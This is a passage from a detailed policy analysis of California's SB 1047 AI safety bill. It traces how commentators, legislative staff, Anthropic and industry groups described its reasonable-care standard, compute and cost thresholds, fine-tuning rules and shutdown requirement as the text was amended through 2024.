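Few lawyers who wrote about the final bill thought developers would have to be certain their models were safe. The lawyers disagreed about whether a developer could tell in advance what counted as reasonable care.

The Accountable AI newsletter took the more relaxed view. Developers would have to take the care expected of a normal organisation that knew it faced risks on this scale, but they would not have to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution. The newsletter saw the standard's flexibility as an advantage in a field without clear-cut rules. It accepted that courts might be too aggressive but thought this should be weighed against the danger of having no safety law.

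This is a reasonable way to think about the bill, but the newsletter mixed up several versions of it. It combined the $10 million fine-tuning threshold from August with a duty from the spring to follow "all covered guidance." The July and final texts only required developers to "consider" guidance, so the newsletter made the bill look stricter than it was, even while defending it.

Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) were more doubtful in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a Lawfare podcast. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, summarised the bill as a kind of statutory negligence regime that the state could enforce even before a specific harm occurred. Kevin Frazier, another law professor, called this a fair reading and said the change to a reasonable care standard had brought the bill closer to traditional liability law. But he pointed out that researchers did not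 know which tests would reveal whether a model was dangerous. Ball, the third speaker, added that nobody knew what it meant for a model to have "materially enabled" a harm.

Wiener had insisted to Frazier in an earlier episode that the bill's language was not ambiguous. Rozenshtein said that legislators often find their own bills clearer than other people do. Ball gave the final text some credit because developers would have to publish their safety plans, which courts could compare to help determine what reasonable care meant.

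That would have taken time. The first developer to be sued would have had few rival plans and no earlier cases to go by. So the uncertainty was real, though Miers exaggerated it when she imagined developers "stuck in endless legal battles". Only court judgments could have fully settled what the standard required, and each one would have made it clearer for the next developer.

### A correction with errors of its own

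The Brookings article appeared on 27 September, two days before the veto, and urged Newsom to judge the bill by its actual text. It is one of the better corrections of the critics' claims because it names the people who made them, quotes their words and explains the relevant law. It also admits that the bill had real problems in the spring, and that one disputed claim about shutdown was "more ambiguous" than a simple misrepresentation.

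All four misrepresentations the article examines came from opponents, however, and it repeats a mistake that Wiener had made in July. It says that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, but the enrolled text put no such limit on injunctions and set a much lower threshold for penalties. Reading the article would have given Newsom a false idea of when the state could act.

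The article also makes a smaller error in saying that developers submitted their safety protocols under penalty of perjury, when the penalty applied to the certificates. The difference matters because a protocol is a plan, and a plan's failure doesn't mean the developer lied.

### The letter of the law or its likely use

Both disputes reflected a disagreement about what an explainer should describe, which Ball and Mowshowitz had argued about in February. Mowshowitz complained that critics imagined officials enforcing every law to the letter. Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he had read the bill more or less that way and saw no practical alternative. Courts had decided very little on the subject SB 1047 covered, so nobody had much basis for predicting how they would treat the bill.

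Ball gave other reasons for taking the bill's literal wording seriously. He argued that officials enforce many laws as written, such as those that apply to building nuclear power plants. Government agencies had also spent two decades stretching existing laws to gain more power. Courts might narrow a broad clause, but only after lawsuits that could bankrupt a young company. And if everyone relied on officials to use a law sensibly, the result would depend on who those officials were, and Ball expected AI to become more politically charged.

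These are good reasons to examine how far a power extends before creating it. A law can outlast the people who promise to use it gently. Mowshowitz replies that courts and prosecutors use common sense. That is probably true in most cases, but it is little help to a company in a case where they don't.

Ball did not follow his own method consistently, though. He left the bill's broad definition of AI out of his February article because he suspected that courts would narrow it, the sort of prediction he declined to make elsewhere. He made a different mistake when he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety risked four years in jail for perjury. He found the flaw himself when he wondered how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false testimony", but he set it aside with the words "I choose to read and interpret the bill as written".

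Reading the bill as written should have led Mowshowitz to the opposite conclusion. "Perjury" is a legal term, and wherever a law uses it, it means a knowing falsehood. A developer who made an honest mistake would therefore be innocent of perjury under the text itself, and would not need a lenient prosecutor or judge. Mowshowitz could have made this point without appealing to how laws work in practice.

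The bill's text supported Ball on another point. Mowshowitz had written that a developer who could not show a model was safe before training would only have to wait until afterwards to certify it. Ball quoted the clause that required such a developer to put security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before training began.

Quoting the bill could not settle how an Attorney General would use it. The best available evidence was probably California's record of enforcing similar laws, such as the state privacy law Wiener mentioned in his July letter. Ball pointed to nuclear regulation and Mowshowitz to how American courts generally behave, but neither looked at how California's Attorney General had acted.

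## Who was covered, and what had to be shut down

A careful reader could learn much about SB 1047's scope from its text, though not how California's Attorney General would act. Supporters told startups that the bill did not apply to them, while critics told developers of open-weight models that they would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. Readers could check the first claim with a definition in the bill and some arithmetic, and the second with a definition alone. For part of 2024, the text supported the critics more than the bill's defenders admitted.

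### From performance to price

The California Legislature's February text set no minimum size for a covered model. A model counted if its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, if people could reasonably expect it to match such a model on common benchmarks, or if it fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. The bill would therefore have covered a small company that matched the largest models, however little computing it used.

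By 8 April the performance test also depended on computing. The California Legislature's 16 April text covered a model if its developer had used enough computing that people could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. This was slightly narrower, because the developer of a model that did surprisingly well for its size could now argue that nobody would have expected such results from so little computing. But that argument would have worked only until other developers learned the same techniques.

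The April test would also have covered smaller models each year. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves annually, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP by 2027. That would cost about $22 million at the 2024 prices worked out below, which a well-funded startup could afford. Supporters who told startups in the spring that the bill would not affect them were right about 2024, but that might have stopped being true before the end of the decade.

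On 5 June the California Legislature dropped the performance test and added the $100 million threshold. Developers would calculate the cost using their reasonable assessment of average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips or had a large discount could not use its own lower costs. The threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

The next version, printed on 20 June, used the price at the start of training, whereas the earlier wording had referred to the time of training. This change was sensible because a large training run can last for months, and the developer had to know before it began whether the bill's duties applied. In July Orrick described the bill's targets as those training "the most powerful and well-funded" models, which was fair by then.

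### What 10^26 FLOP cost in 2024

The calculation requires a chip speed and an hourly price. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It is reasonable to assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which comes to 1.44 × 10^18 operations per hour.

At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million chip-hours. Rental prices varied a lot during the year, so the table uses three different prices.

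| Assumed price of one H100 for an hour | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | $42 million |
| $2.50 | $174 million | $52 million |
| $4.00 | $278 million | $83 million |

Wiener's May estimate of $100 million for a 10^26 FLOP model was therefore about right, or a little low. But an H100 is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and a developer that could do the whole run that way would pay about $87 million at $2.50 an hour. That is below the dollar threshold, so the bill would not apply.

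Still, very few companies could spend these sums on training one model. A startup with $50,000 for fine-tuning could buy 20,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold. A founder who heard in June that the bill did not apply to such a company was correctly informed. The claim that "startups are exempt" was right for nearly all firms, even though the bill did not exempt startups as such.

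The bill could still have affected small companies. Until 20 June, it required the developer of a covered model to place "reasonable requirements" on people who built derivatives, so a startup might have received new contract terms from its supplier. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the final bill also barred a covered developer's contractors from punishing whistleblowers. That would have been the only duty for a ten-person firm doing contract work for a large AI company.

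### Fine-tuning without a price floor

The critics had a better case about fine-tuning. Until 5 June, the bill set no point at which a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative. The 5 June text set that point at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuners could not apply that rule without knowing how much computing the original had used, so the text also required the original developer to give them enough information to determine whether they had reached the threshold.

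The 20 June text replaced the percentage with a flat 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That was 30 percent of the computing used to train a base model at the main threshold, but only 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much. As base models grew, a fine-tuner would have become responsible for its version after doing a smaller share of the computing.

The $100 million threshold applied to models trained from scratch. Under the new clause, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted once someone had used enough computing on it, whatever that cost. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could reset the amount of computing by regulation. It could not change the $100 million threshold, but that threshold did not protect fine-tuners.

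A company that fine-tuned a covered model could have taken on the bill's duties after spending far less than $100 million, even though the original model had cost someone more than that to train. From 2027, a state office would have set the spending threshold for fine-tuning. Assembly staff missed this in the most prominent part of their June report for the California Legislature, which said that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train" and that only new legislation could alter the threshold.

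In practice the risk to an ordinary startup was small. No model existing at the time was large enough to be covered, so nobody could yet fine-tune a covered one. The division would have had to cut the fine-tuning threshold a thousandfold to cover the startup with $50,000. Its regulations had to reflect scientific evidence and widely accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. If the division issued no regulations, the original threshold stayed in place.

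There were technical reasons to lower the threshold somewhat, though. The same staff report questioned whether an original developer could take responsibility for so much later training, since a tiny amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But lowering the threshold would have done little to stop such people. It would have moved responsibility from the original developer to whoever did the fine-tuning, and someone who removes safeguards to attack a power grid would probably ignore a requirement to file a safety protocol.

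The bill's text from 20 June to 19 August gave a basis for worrying about what a regulator might do later, but it did not support the claim that the bill already covered anyone who fine-tuned a model.

### The August floor, and a slip in the drafting

The August amendments added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. They also added "and cost" to the definition of a developer, so using enough computing power no longer made someone a developer by itself. The amendments let the Government Operations Agency reset the computing thresholds with the new board's approval.

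At $2.50 an hour, $10 million buys about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The agency could therefore have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to about a fifth of its original level. Because of the dollar floor, cutting it further would have had no effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz went further in his August guide and wrote that the agency could raise the computing thresholds but "cannot lower them". Nothing in the bill prevented it from lowering them. He reasoned that by 2027 computing would be so cheap that only the dollar thresholds would matter. For the main threshold, the price of an H100-hour's worth of computing had to fall from $2.50 to $1.44, which was easy to believe. For fine-tuning, it had to fall to 48 cents. He was "very confident" about the main threshold and only presumed the same for fine-tuning. He was right to be less sure about fine-tuning, but his conclusion treated both as settled.

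The amendments also seem to have introduced a mistake. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the list of derivatives includes a copy of a model that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. The cost condition looks backwards because it excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1,000, which was surely meant to be a derivative, with the original developer still responsible for it. Another paragraph of the bill would have covered that copy only if someone had combined it with other software.

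Read literally, the slip would have freed open-weight developers from the responsibility that worried them most. The section-by-section summary avoids the problem by defining a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. Mowshowitz told readers that the original developer remained responsible for cheaper fine-tunes, and he commented on the next paragraph of the definition without mentioning this one. A court would probably have agreed with both explainers, because the Legislature had instructed that the act be construed liberally to carry out its purposes. But a developer facing a penalty over a cheaply modified copy would certainly have raised the literal reading.

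### Was the coverage claim a misrepresentation?

Brookings said that potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill was that it directly applied to small businesses, startups and academics. Brookings was right about the great majority of them, though its claim about direct application doesn't rule out effects through contracts.

One of the Brookings examples is weaker than the others. Andreessen Horowitz had written that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and Brookings attributed this to a misreading of the definition of "developer". But the firm was writing on 2 August, when the bill had no dollar test for fine-tuning, and Brookings judged its statement against a definition that the legislature had since fixed. The statement was literally defensible but misleading, because a founder would not have guessed that the amount of computing required would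 cost around $50 million. Brookings could have explained this and still corrected the impression the firm gave.

Brookings also wrongly stated that the bill's original definition relied only on the amount of computing. The February text had two clauses that could cover a model based on its performance, and these had given startups the most reason to worry. Brookings told readers that the board could raise the thresholds if they became a problem, but didn't mention that the state could lower the computing thresholds.

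### Whose copies had to stop?

If "full shutdown" included copies that other people had downloaded, the developer of an open-weight covered model could not have met the requirement.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop | A downloaded copy on a stranger's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | The model, its copies and its derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Included, if read literally |
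| 5 June | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or a computing cluster, with an exclusion for some licensed copies | Excluded |
| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Disputed |
| 19 August | Training, and models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Excluded |

Wiener's office told *Asterisk* that the spring wording meant the developer's own copies. But the bill defined "person" to include any individual, company or nongovernmental group. It defined "developer" separately and used that word throughout the duties that followed, so the drafters could have used it here if they had meant developers. Brookings later wrote that versions before 20 June had "unambiguously required developer control". The February and April texts did not, and even the 5 June version included computers held by cloud companies.

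The 5 June exclusion was for a covered model that someone had obtained under a public licence, meaning one "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. A developer that releases open weights doesn't choose who downloads them or negotiate terms with each user. A company that negotiated its own contract for a model would not have qualified.

The main definition no longer covered copies on strangers' laptops, so the exclusion mattered mostly for someone who ran a downloaded model on a rented cluster. Without the exclusion, the definition would have covered that copy because it was on a cloud company's machines.

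The exclusion did what open-weight developers wanted, but few of them would have understood its wording. MultiState told its readers that the shutdown requirement did not apply to these models, but explained which models they were by quoting the statute's phrase about discretionary licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was unnecessarily hard to interpret, and its own misquotation of the text is some evidence of that. The chamber's version referred to a licence "not created by the licensor", which would have made the exclusion depend on who wrote the licence. Assembly staff reproduced the passage containing this error in their June report.

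### One definition, two honest quotations

The 20 June text removed the licence exclusion and replaced the whole definition of a full shutdown, which now meant stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

Critics could point to the second item, which had no limit even though the third did. Lawyers usually assume such a difference is deliberate, so "a covered model" might well have meant every instance of the model, including those on other people's computers.

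Supporters could point to the third item and to the definition of a derivative, which began with "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative, and the developer had to be able to stop it only if the developer controlled it. On this reading, the second item referred to the original model held by the developer.

The supporters had the better argument. If the second item already included every copy anywhere, there was no point in limiting the third to copies under the developer's control. The critics' reading also oddly required a developer to be able to stop an exact copy on someone's laptop but not a copy its owner had changed slightly. Still, readers had to combine two definitions to see this, and the list included the words "a covered model", so Brookings treated Fei-Fei Li's later objection to the "kill switch" as ambiguous and not simply false.

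Even the June committee report could be quoted accurately in support of either reading of the shutdown requirement. Its opening included an assurance to the open-source community that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control". A few pages later, its summary of the bill listed "a covered model" with no such limit.

The August amendments fixed the problem by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item, which reduced the number of copies a full shutdown had to cover. They also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following" in the line above the list, which made clear that the developer had to be able to stop everything still covered. Under the June wording, a developer might have argued that it had carried out a full shutdown once it stopped training, even if the finished model was still running.

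The section-by-section summary says that the shutdown requirement does not apply to copies other people use after a release, because the developer does not control them. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, and wrote that critics who thought the bill would destroy open models had it "backwards" because open models had received a "special exemption". He was right about the text of 19 August, but the legislature had added the wording that most clearly supported him only the day before he published.

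The limit depended on whether the developer controlled the copy, and it applied to closed models too, so "exemption" was a poor description. If thieves copied a closed model's weights, the developer would have had no duty to be able to shut down the stolen copies. The bill didn't define "controlled", which left some harder cases to the courts, such as a copy that a customer runs on its own servers under a contract that lets the developer disable it.

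Mowshowitz still worried, as he had in February, that the limit could be a serious problem in a real emergency. The bill partly addressed this by requiring companies that rented out large clusters to be able to cut off their biggest customers, whether they were training models or running them. This could have stopped a downloaded model on a very large rented cluster, but not one on someone's own computers.

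## What legislators and their staff took up

The June and August changes to coverage and shutdown addressed complaints that critics had been making for months. An explainer may have made a complaint first without influencing the bill, because legislative staff may never have read it. A committee report that quotes the explainer is better evidence of influence, and so is an amendment that copies an unusual figure from it. A missing citation is only weak evidence that an explainer had no influence, since staff read plenty that they don't cite.

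### What Senate staff conceded in April

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard the bill on 2 April. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had written to object to the "positive safety determination", later called the limited duty exemption, which would have spared developers of apparently harmless models most of the bill's duties. The coalition complained that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had made the determination. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop the training of frontier models altogether.

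Staff printed the complaint, then corrected it in the next paragraph by explaining that the bill only told developers to determine *whether* they could make the finding. Staff expected most developers to be unable to make it before training, but those developers could still go ahead under the bill's safeguards. The correction was right and easy to check, yet the day after the hearing CalChamber still reported on its website that the bill would require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training".

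Staff agreed with the coalition on other points. The coalition had written that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition of a covered model meant in practice, and staff asked who would choose the benchmarks for the similar-performance test. They also called the duty to follow outside guidance "arguably overly vague". Wiener promised to work on both problems. The 16 April version shortened the list of guidance, and the 5 June version dropped the performance test.

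LegiScan lists the 5 June changes as "author's amendments", so they came from Wiener, not a committee. The promise in the Senate report is the best-documented reason for dropping the test.

The $100 million threshold probably began as a way to reassure startups. In the April report, Wiener describes covered models as "today costing in excess of $100 million dollars", and Encode Justice gives the same figure. The bill had no cost test at the time, so both were estimating what 10^26 FLOP would cost. Two months later, the estimate became part of the legal definition, and supporters who had been giving startups this roughly accurate figure could now cite the bill's text.

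The requirement for independent audits is easier to trace. The Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The committee's staff quoted the letter in their report and suggested that Wiener consider mandatory audits, and the Assembly committee added them in June. The Assembly staff did not credit the institute, but they very likely saw the recommendation, because they called the Senate report comprehensive and quoted several pages of it.

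### Setting the record straight

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its report for the hearing on 18 June. It begins by quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks up to human extinction. Most readers would have seen from this opening that the report was not neutral. Staff then promised "to set the record straight" about the bill's cost, licensing and shutdown rules.

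The staff wrote that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million to train and that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments, but they did not estimate what the assessments would cost. Chris Painter gave members an estimate at the hearing. He is policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and took no position on the bill. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he says that testing the models then available took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. For a $100 million model, that would be a single-digit percentage of the training cost. His estimate supports the staff's claim well, although it leaves out audits, legal advice and any safeguards a developer might need after a bad result.

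The staff's answer on licensing was weaker. They wrote that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime", but their own amendments would have required developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

Staff assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". A model's developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, rather than into the model itself. This explanation was helpful, and it was needed partly because Senate staff had used the phrase "kill switch" in April and described it as stopping every copy "on all computers and storage devices".

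### How a complaint about the exemption made the bill stricter

The Chamber sent the Assembly committee almost the same catch-22 passage, updated to use the new term "limited duty exemption". This time staff agreed that developers were in "an impossible position" because they had to judge a model before it existed.

The complaint had weakened since April, because the decision before training was now optional. Under the bill, developers were also to test the finished model and see whether it qualified then. Assembly staff left out this second chance to qualify, although the clause appears, mixed in with its replacement, in the amended text at the end of their report. The Chamber was right that hardly anyone could use the exemption before training, but its conclusion that the bill prevented training was still false. The staff quoted that conclusion without the correction their Senate colleagues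 had made.

They then removed the exemption. They reasoned that if the bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely. The Chamber had complained that developers could not be exempted from the duties in time, and the result was that the duties applied to every developer of a covered model.

Dean Ball objected in February to judging a model before training it, two months before the coalition's complaint appeared in the Senate report. The Assembly staff quoted the Chamber, not Ball. His article may have influenced the Chamber or the staff, but in the written record the outcome is credited to the Chamber's letter, although the Chamber had not asked for it.

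Staff also removed the shutdown rule's licence exclusion after quoting the Chamber's complaint about it.

### A copied model, a knife and 200,000 tokens

Other changes seem to have come from the staff's own reading. The 5 June text counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, and staff believed that derivatives were exempt from most of the bill's duties. They pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. Critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that original developers were responsible for too many derivatives.

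The trick probably would not have worked, because the release duties applied to the developer of the "nonderivative version" of a model, wording that seems meant to keep the original developer responsible. Still, a simple fix avoided any argument over whether copies were covered. The new text applied the main duties to "covered models and covered model derivatives".

Staff found another gap in the rule that a harm counted only if it would be much harder to cause without a covered model. They imagined a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Its developer might escape the bill because a person could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had only meant to exclude information people could find elsewhere, and staff rewrote the exclusion to say that. (One stabbing spree would probably not have been a critical harm anyway, but the same argument could have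 excused a much larger attack.)

The staff's most technical objection concerned the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To show why an original developer might be unable to guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining, they compared two numbers:

- GPT-4's training data, at 13 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), according to leaked specifications;
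- the 50 to 100 examples after which OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour when fine-tuned, at most about 200,000 tokens.

The first number is 65 million times the second. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, its behaviour would begin to change after about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP of fine-tuning. That is about a twenty-millionth of the threshold, and one H100 chip would take roughly an hour to do it at the speed assumed earlier.

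The comparison shows how easily someone can change a model's behaviour, but not how easily they can make it dangerous. A hundred examples might teach a model to answer in a different tone or stop refusing requests, but they would not teach it much biology. Staff noted that the leaked figures might be unreliable and that nobody yet knew how much fine-tuning would make a safe model unsafe. They responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing thresholds from 2027.

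Howard had made a similar point with his Qwen 2 example on 17 June, a day before the committee's report, but he can hardly have been its source. Assemblymember Joe Patterson recalled at the hearing that people had been studying the amendments outside his office the day before, so staff had already drafted them when Howard published. The report does not cite Howard's April submission either, though it had reached the bill's authors in time. Staff cited a Twitter post and OpenAI's guide for the fine-tuning comparison.

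### Where the definition of AI came from

Committee staff answered Howard on 19 June, telling him that the definition of AI came from AB 2885 and sending him two pages that showed how AB 2885's drafters had combined earlier definitions. Howard published the pages the same day, but he presented the new information as confirming his argument rather than as a reason to reconsider it.

The explanation Howard received was incomplete. The definition he had criticised two days earlier matches, word for word, one that the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote for SB 1047 in April. Senate staff took "engineered or machine-based" from a federal standards agency and most of the rest from international definitions, and dropped the examples. They said they had worked on it with Wiener and others. The June amendments brought AB 2885's slightly different wording into SB 1047 a day before staff wrote to Howard.

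The Senate report supports his main point better than his own post does, because it reproduces the earlier definitions in full. Those definitions describe an "AI system" or a "machine-based system". The March version of the bill already used similar language to define an "artificial intelligence model", so the mismatch predated the committee's definition. Such borrowing is common, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most regulatory definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" to a small number of sources.

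But the legislative history does not show that the bill failed to cover models. In its report on AB 2885, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted 63 bills and resolutions in the 2023–24 session that mentioned artificial intelligence. It proposed one broad definition that each bill could narrow for its own purpose. SB 1047 narrowed it with computing and cost thresholds. On that understanding, the word "system" was only a starting point, and a court would have had little reason to interpret it in a way that left the rest of the bill without effect.

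Howard wanted the legislature to replace "covered model" with "covered system". He obtained a reply and some useful documents, but every later version of the bill kept "covered model".

### What members heard on 18 June

Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "light touch" throughout the hearing. Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, replied, "Nobody else has described it to me quite that way". He praised the staff report but said he had not had time to hear from everyone affected. Wiener's office used the phrase again in August when the Assembly passed the bill.

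Members mostly asked about broad arguments. Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting and what would happen if California slowed AI development. Josh Hoover asked the opponents what a better balance would look like. These questions could have come from almost any explainer or from a lobbyist. Nobody cited a guide or an annotated reading, though Wiener complained of "inaccurate information and some scare tactics online" about startups.

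Wiener then made two inaccurate claims to the committee himself, and no member challenged either. He said that the Attorney General could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had not done the safety evaluation. The staff report in front of members contradicted this, and he repeated the mistake in his July letter. He also said that a developer who had done the evaluation was protected, but the bill also required safeguards and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

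When Wiener described the bill's liability as much narrower than existing law, Patterson asked whether it would stop other lawsuits. Wiener said no, because ordinary tort law would still apply. Members probably learned more from this short exchange than from the long comparison before it.

The opponents who testified were more moderate than many of their allies online. A witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company said "in all honesty" the bill would not cover its present model. He worried that regulating the largest models would affect companies that built on them, and that his own company might one day spend $100 million on training. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said the amendments had given the bill a "more straightforward list of requirements" and helped clarify the shutdown rule, but had done little about her main concerns. Neither witness mentioned jail, although the Chamber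 warned of "potential criminal liability" in its written statement in the staff report.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, wanted a bill that people could understand and follow. She said nobody had told her directly of any objection to the definition of critical harm. The Future of Life Institute had objected in an April letter that the definition's threshold of $500 million in damage was too high. The Senate staff quoted that letter in their report, but the criticism apparently had not reached her.

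The committee passed the bill by 8 votes to 0. The vote is weak evidence that the staff's explanations persuaded members, because they also knew that the Judiciary Committee would hear the bill next and that Wiener had promised more changes.

### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Its position was "support if amended", meaning it opposed the current text but would support the bill if the legislature made all of its changes. It wanted the state to let developers design their own safety protocols, and to hold them responsible if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Most of its requests were specific enough to compare with the final text.

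| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division, though a larger board remained |
| Let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | The agency could change the computing threshold in either direction |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Large penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
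| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Included |
| Remove perjury | Removed |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | $10 million, alongside the existing computing threshold |
| Drop the uniform pricing rules | Dropped |
| Drop the identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |
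| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | Kept |

Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns. Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that Wiener believed he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". According to *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, he was also trying to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google.

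The $10 million figure is the strongest evidence that Anthropic caused some of the changes, because the July text measured fine-tuning only in FLOP and Anthropic had proposed that exact amount. The transfer of powers to the Government Operations Agency also closely follows Anthropic's letter. The end of the Frontier Model Division had more than one likely cause. In June, Irwin had doubted that the state could hire enough experts for the division and had suggested a shorter list of tasks. Wiener had replied that he expected further changes.

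The removal of the perjury clause is even harder to attribute. CalChamber had objected to the clause in April, and Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had made jail a central part of their campaigns. Anthropic listed perjury among its "minor changes" and said only that such terms were "not essential" to the bill's aims. It never claimed that developers would go to prison for honest mistakes, so its letter gave Wiener a way to drop the clause without accepting that misreading. But the publicity about jail had also made the clause politically harder to keep. Anthropic's letter and the publicity probably both mattered, and nothing in the letters or in Wiener's statements shows how much each contributed.

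The new shutdown wording, which limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer", was the clearest response to a disputed reading of the bill. Anthropic had not asked for this change, but open-source critics had been complaining about downloaded copies since the spring. Wiener told Zeff that the August changes built on earlier ones made for the open-source community, but he did not name a particular critic or document.

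Anthropic asked for the removal of another ambiguity in the July text, which could be read as barring a developer from letting outsiders test a model until the developer had tested it. Anthropic proposed a narrow fix, which was possible here but not for the Chamber's catch-22. The final bill exempted use for training and evaluation from the duties that applied before release.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". This was true, and it contradicted what Wiener had told the Assembly committee. He then accepted part of Anthropic's request, and the change to penalties brought the bill closer to his own description of it.

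On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "halfway" between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain. It warned that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, a power that Wiener and several of his allies had left out of their explanations. It also worried that the new rules would require auditors to check compliance with the whole bill, including its duties of reasonable care, under conditions set partly by a state agency.

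Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". The criticism is fair for the pricing rules and the perjury clause, which Wiener dropped only in August, but less fair for startups and open models, since he had made large changes for them in June.

### The floor alert

Some opponents had stopped asking for clearer wording and now objected to the bill itself. On 23 August, the business coalition sent Assembly members CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, a two-page appeal to vote no. It called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had taken a similar position four days earlier, thanking the Assembly for adding "flexibility and clarity" but still objecting to the bill's basic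 approach.

The coalition had a consistent reason for this. It wanted rules to be national and to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the technology itself. Rewriting a definition could not meet either demand. The coalition also acknowledged that amendments had dealt with "the timing of training", so it knew the catch-22 it had raised was gone.

But some of the alert was out of date. The coalition quoted a rule that cloud companies must predict whether a customer intends to use a cluster "to deploy a covered model", but the June amendments had replaced "deploy" with "train". The coalition also described a kill switch that developers would need for use "in the event of an emergency". That phrase had applied to cloud companies, and staff had struck it out in June.

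The coalition compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car, and then holding the designer "automatically liable". Wiener had said at the June hearing that he had rejected automatic liability, and the August text required only reasonable care. The alert also listed automated phishing campaigns as critical harms, without mentioning that a campaign would count only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

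One of the coalition's arguments became more accurate as the bill changed. In April, the coalition wrote that the bill equated a model's size with its risk and was therefore "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". That was not quite right, because the bill still had its performance test. When the coalition repeated the argument in almost the same words in August, the test was gone, and the bill would not have covered a small but dangerous model at all.

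The Assembly voted on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported that evening that the bill had passed by 41 votes to 9, but the official count was 48 to 16, probably because members can add their votes after the roll call. The 41 votes first reported were the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat Assembly.

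## What reporters, members of Congress and the governor repeated

On the evening the Assembly passed SB 1047, Ghaffary (2024) wrote in a Bloomberg news report, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, that the bill "requires companies to make sure their technology doesn't cause major harm". This was the reporter's own summary. The bill had required only reasonable care since 19 August. Critics had claimed for months that developers would have to guarantee safety, and supporters had repeatedly corrected them. The sentence presented the critics' claim as fact, though the reporter probably just wanted a short opening.

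### Six news reports

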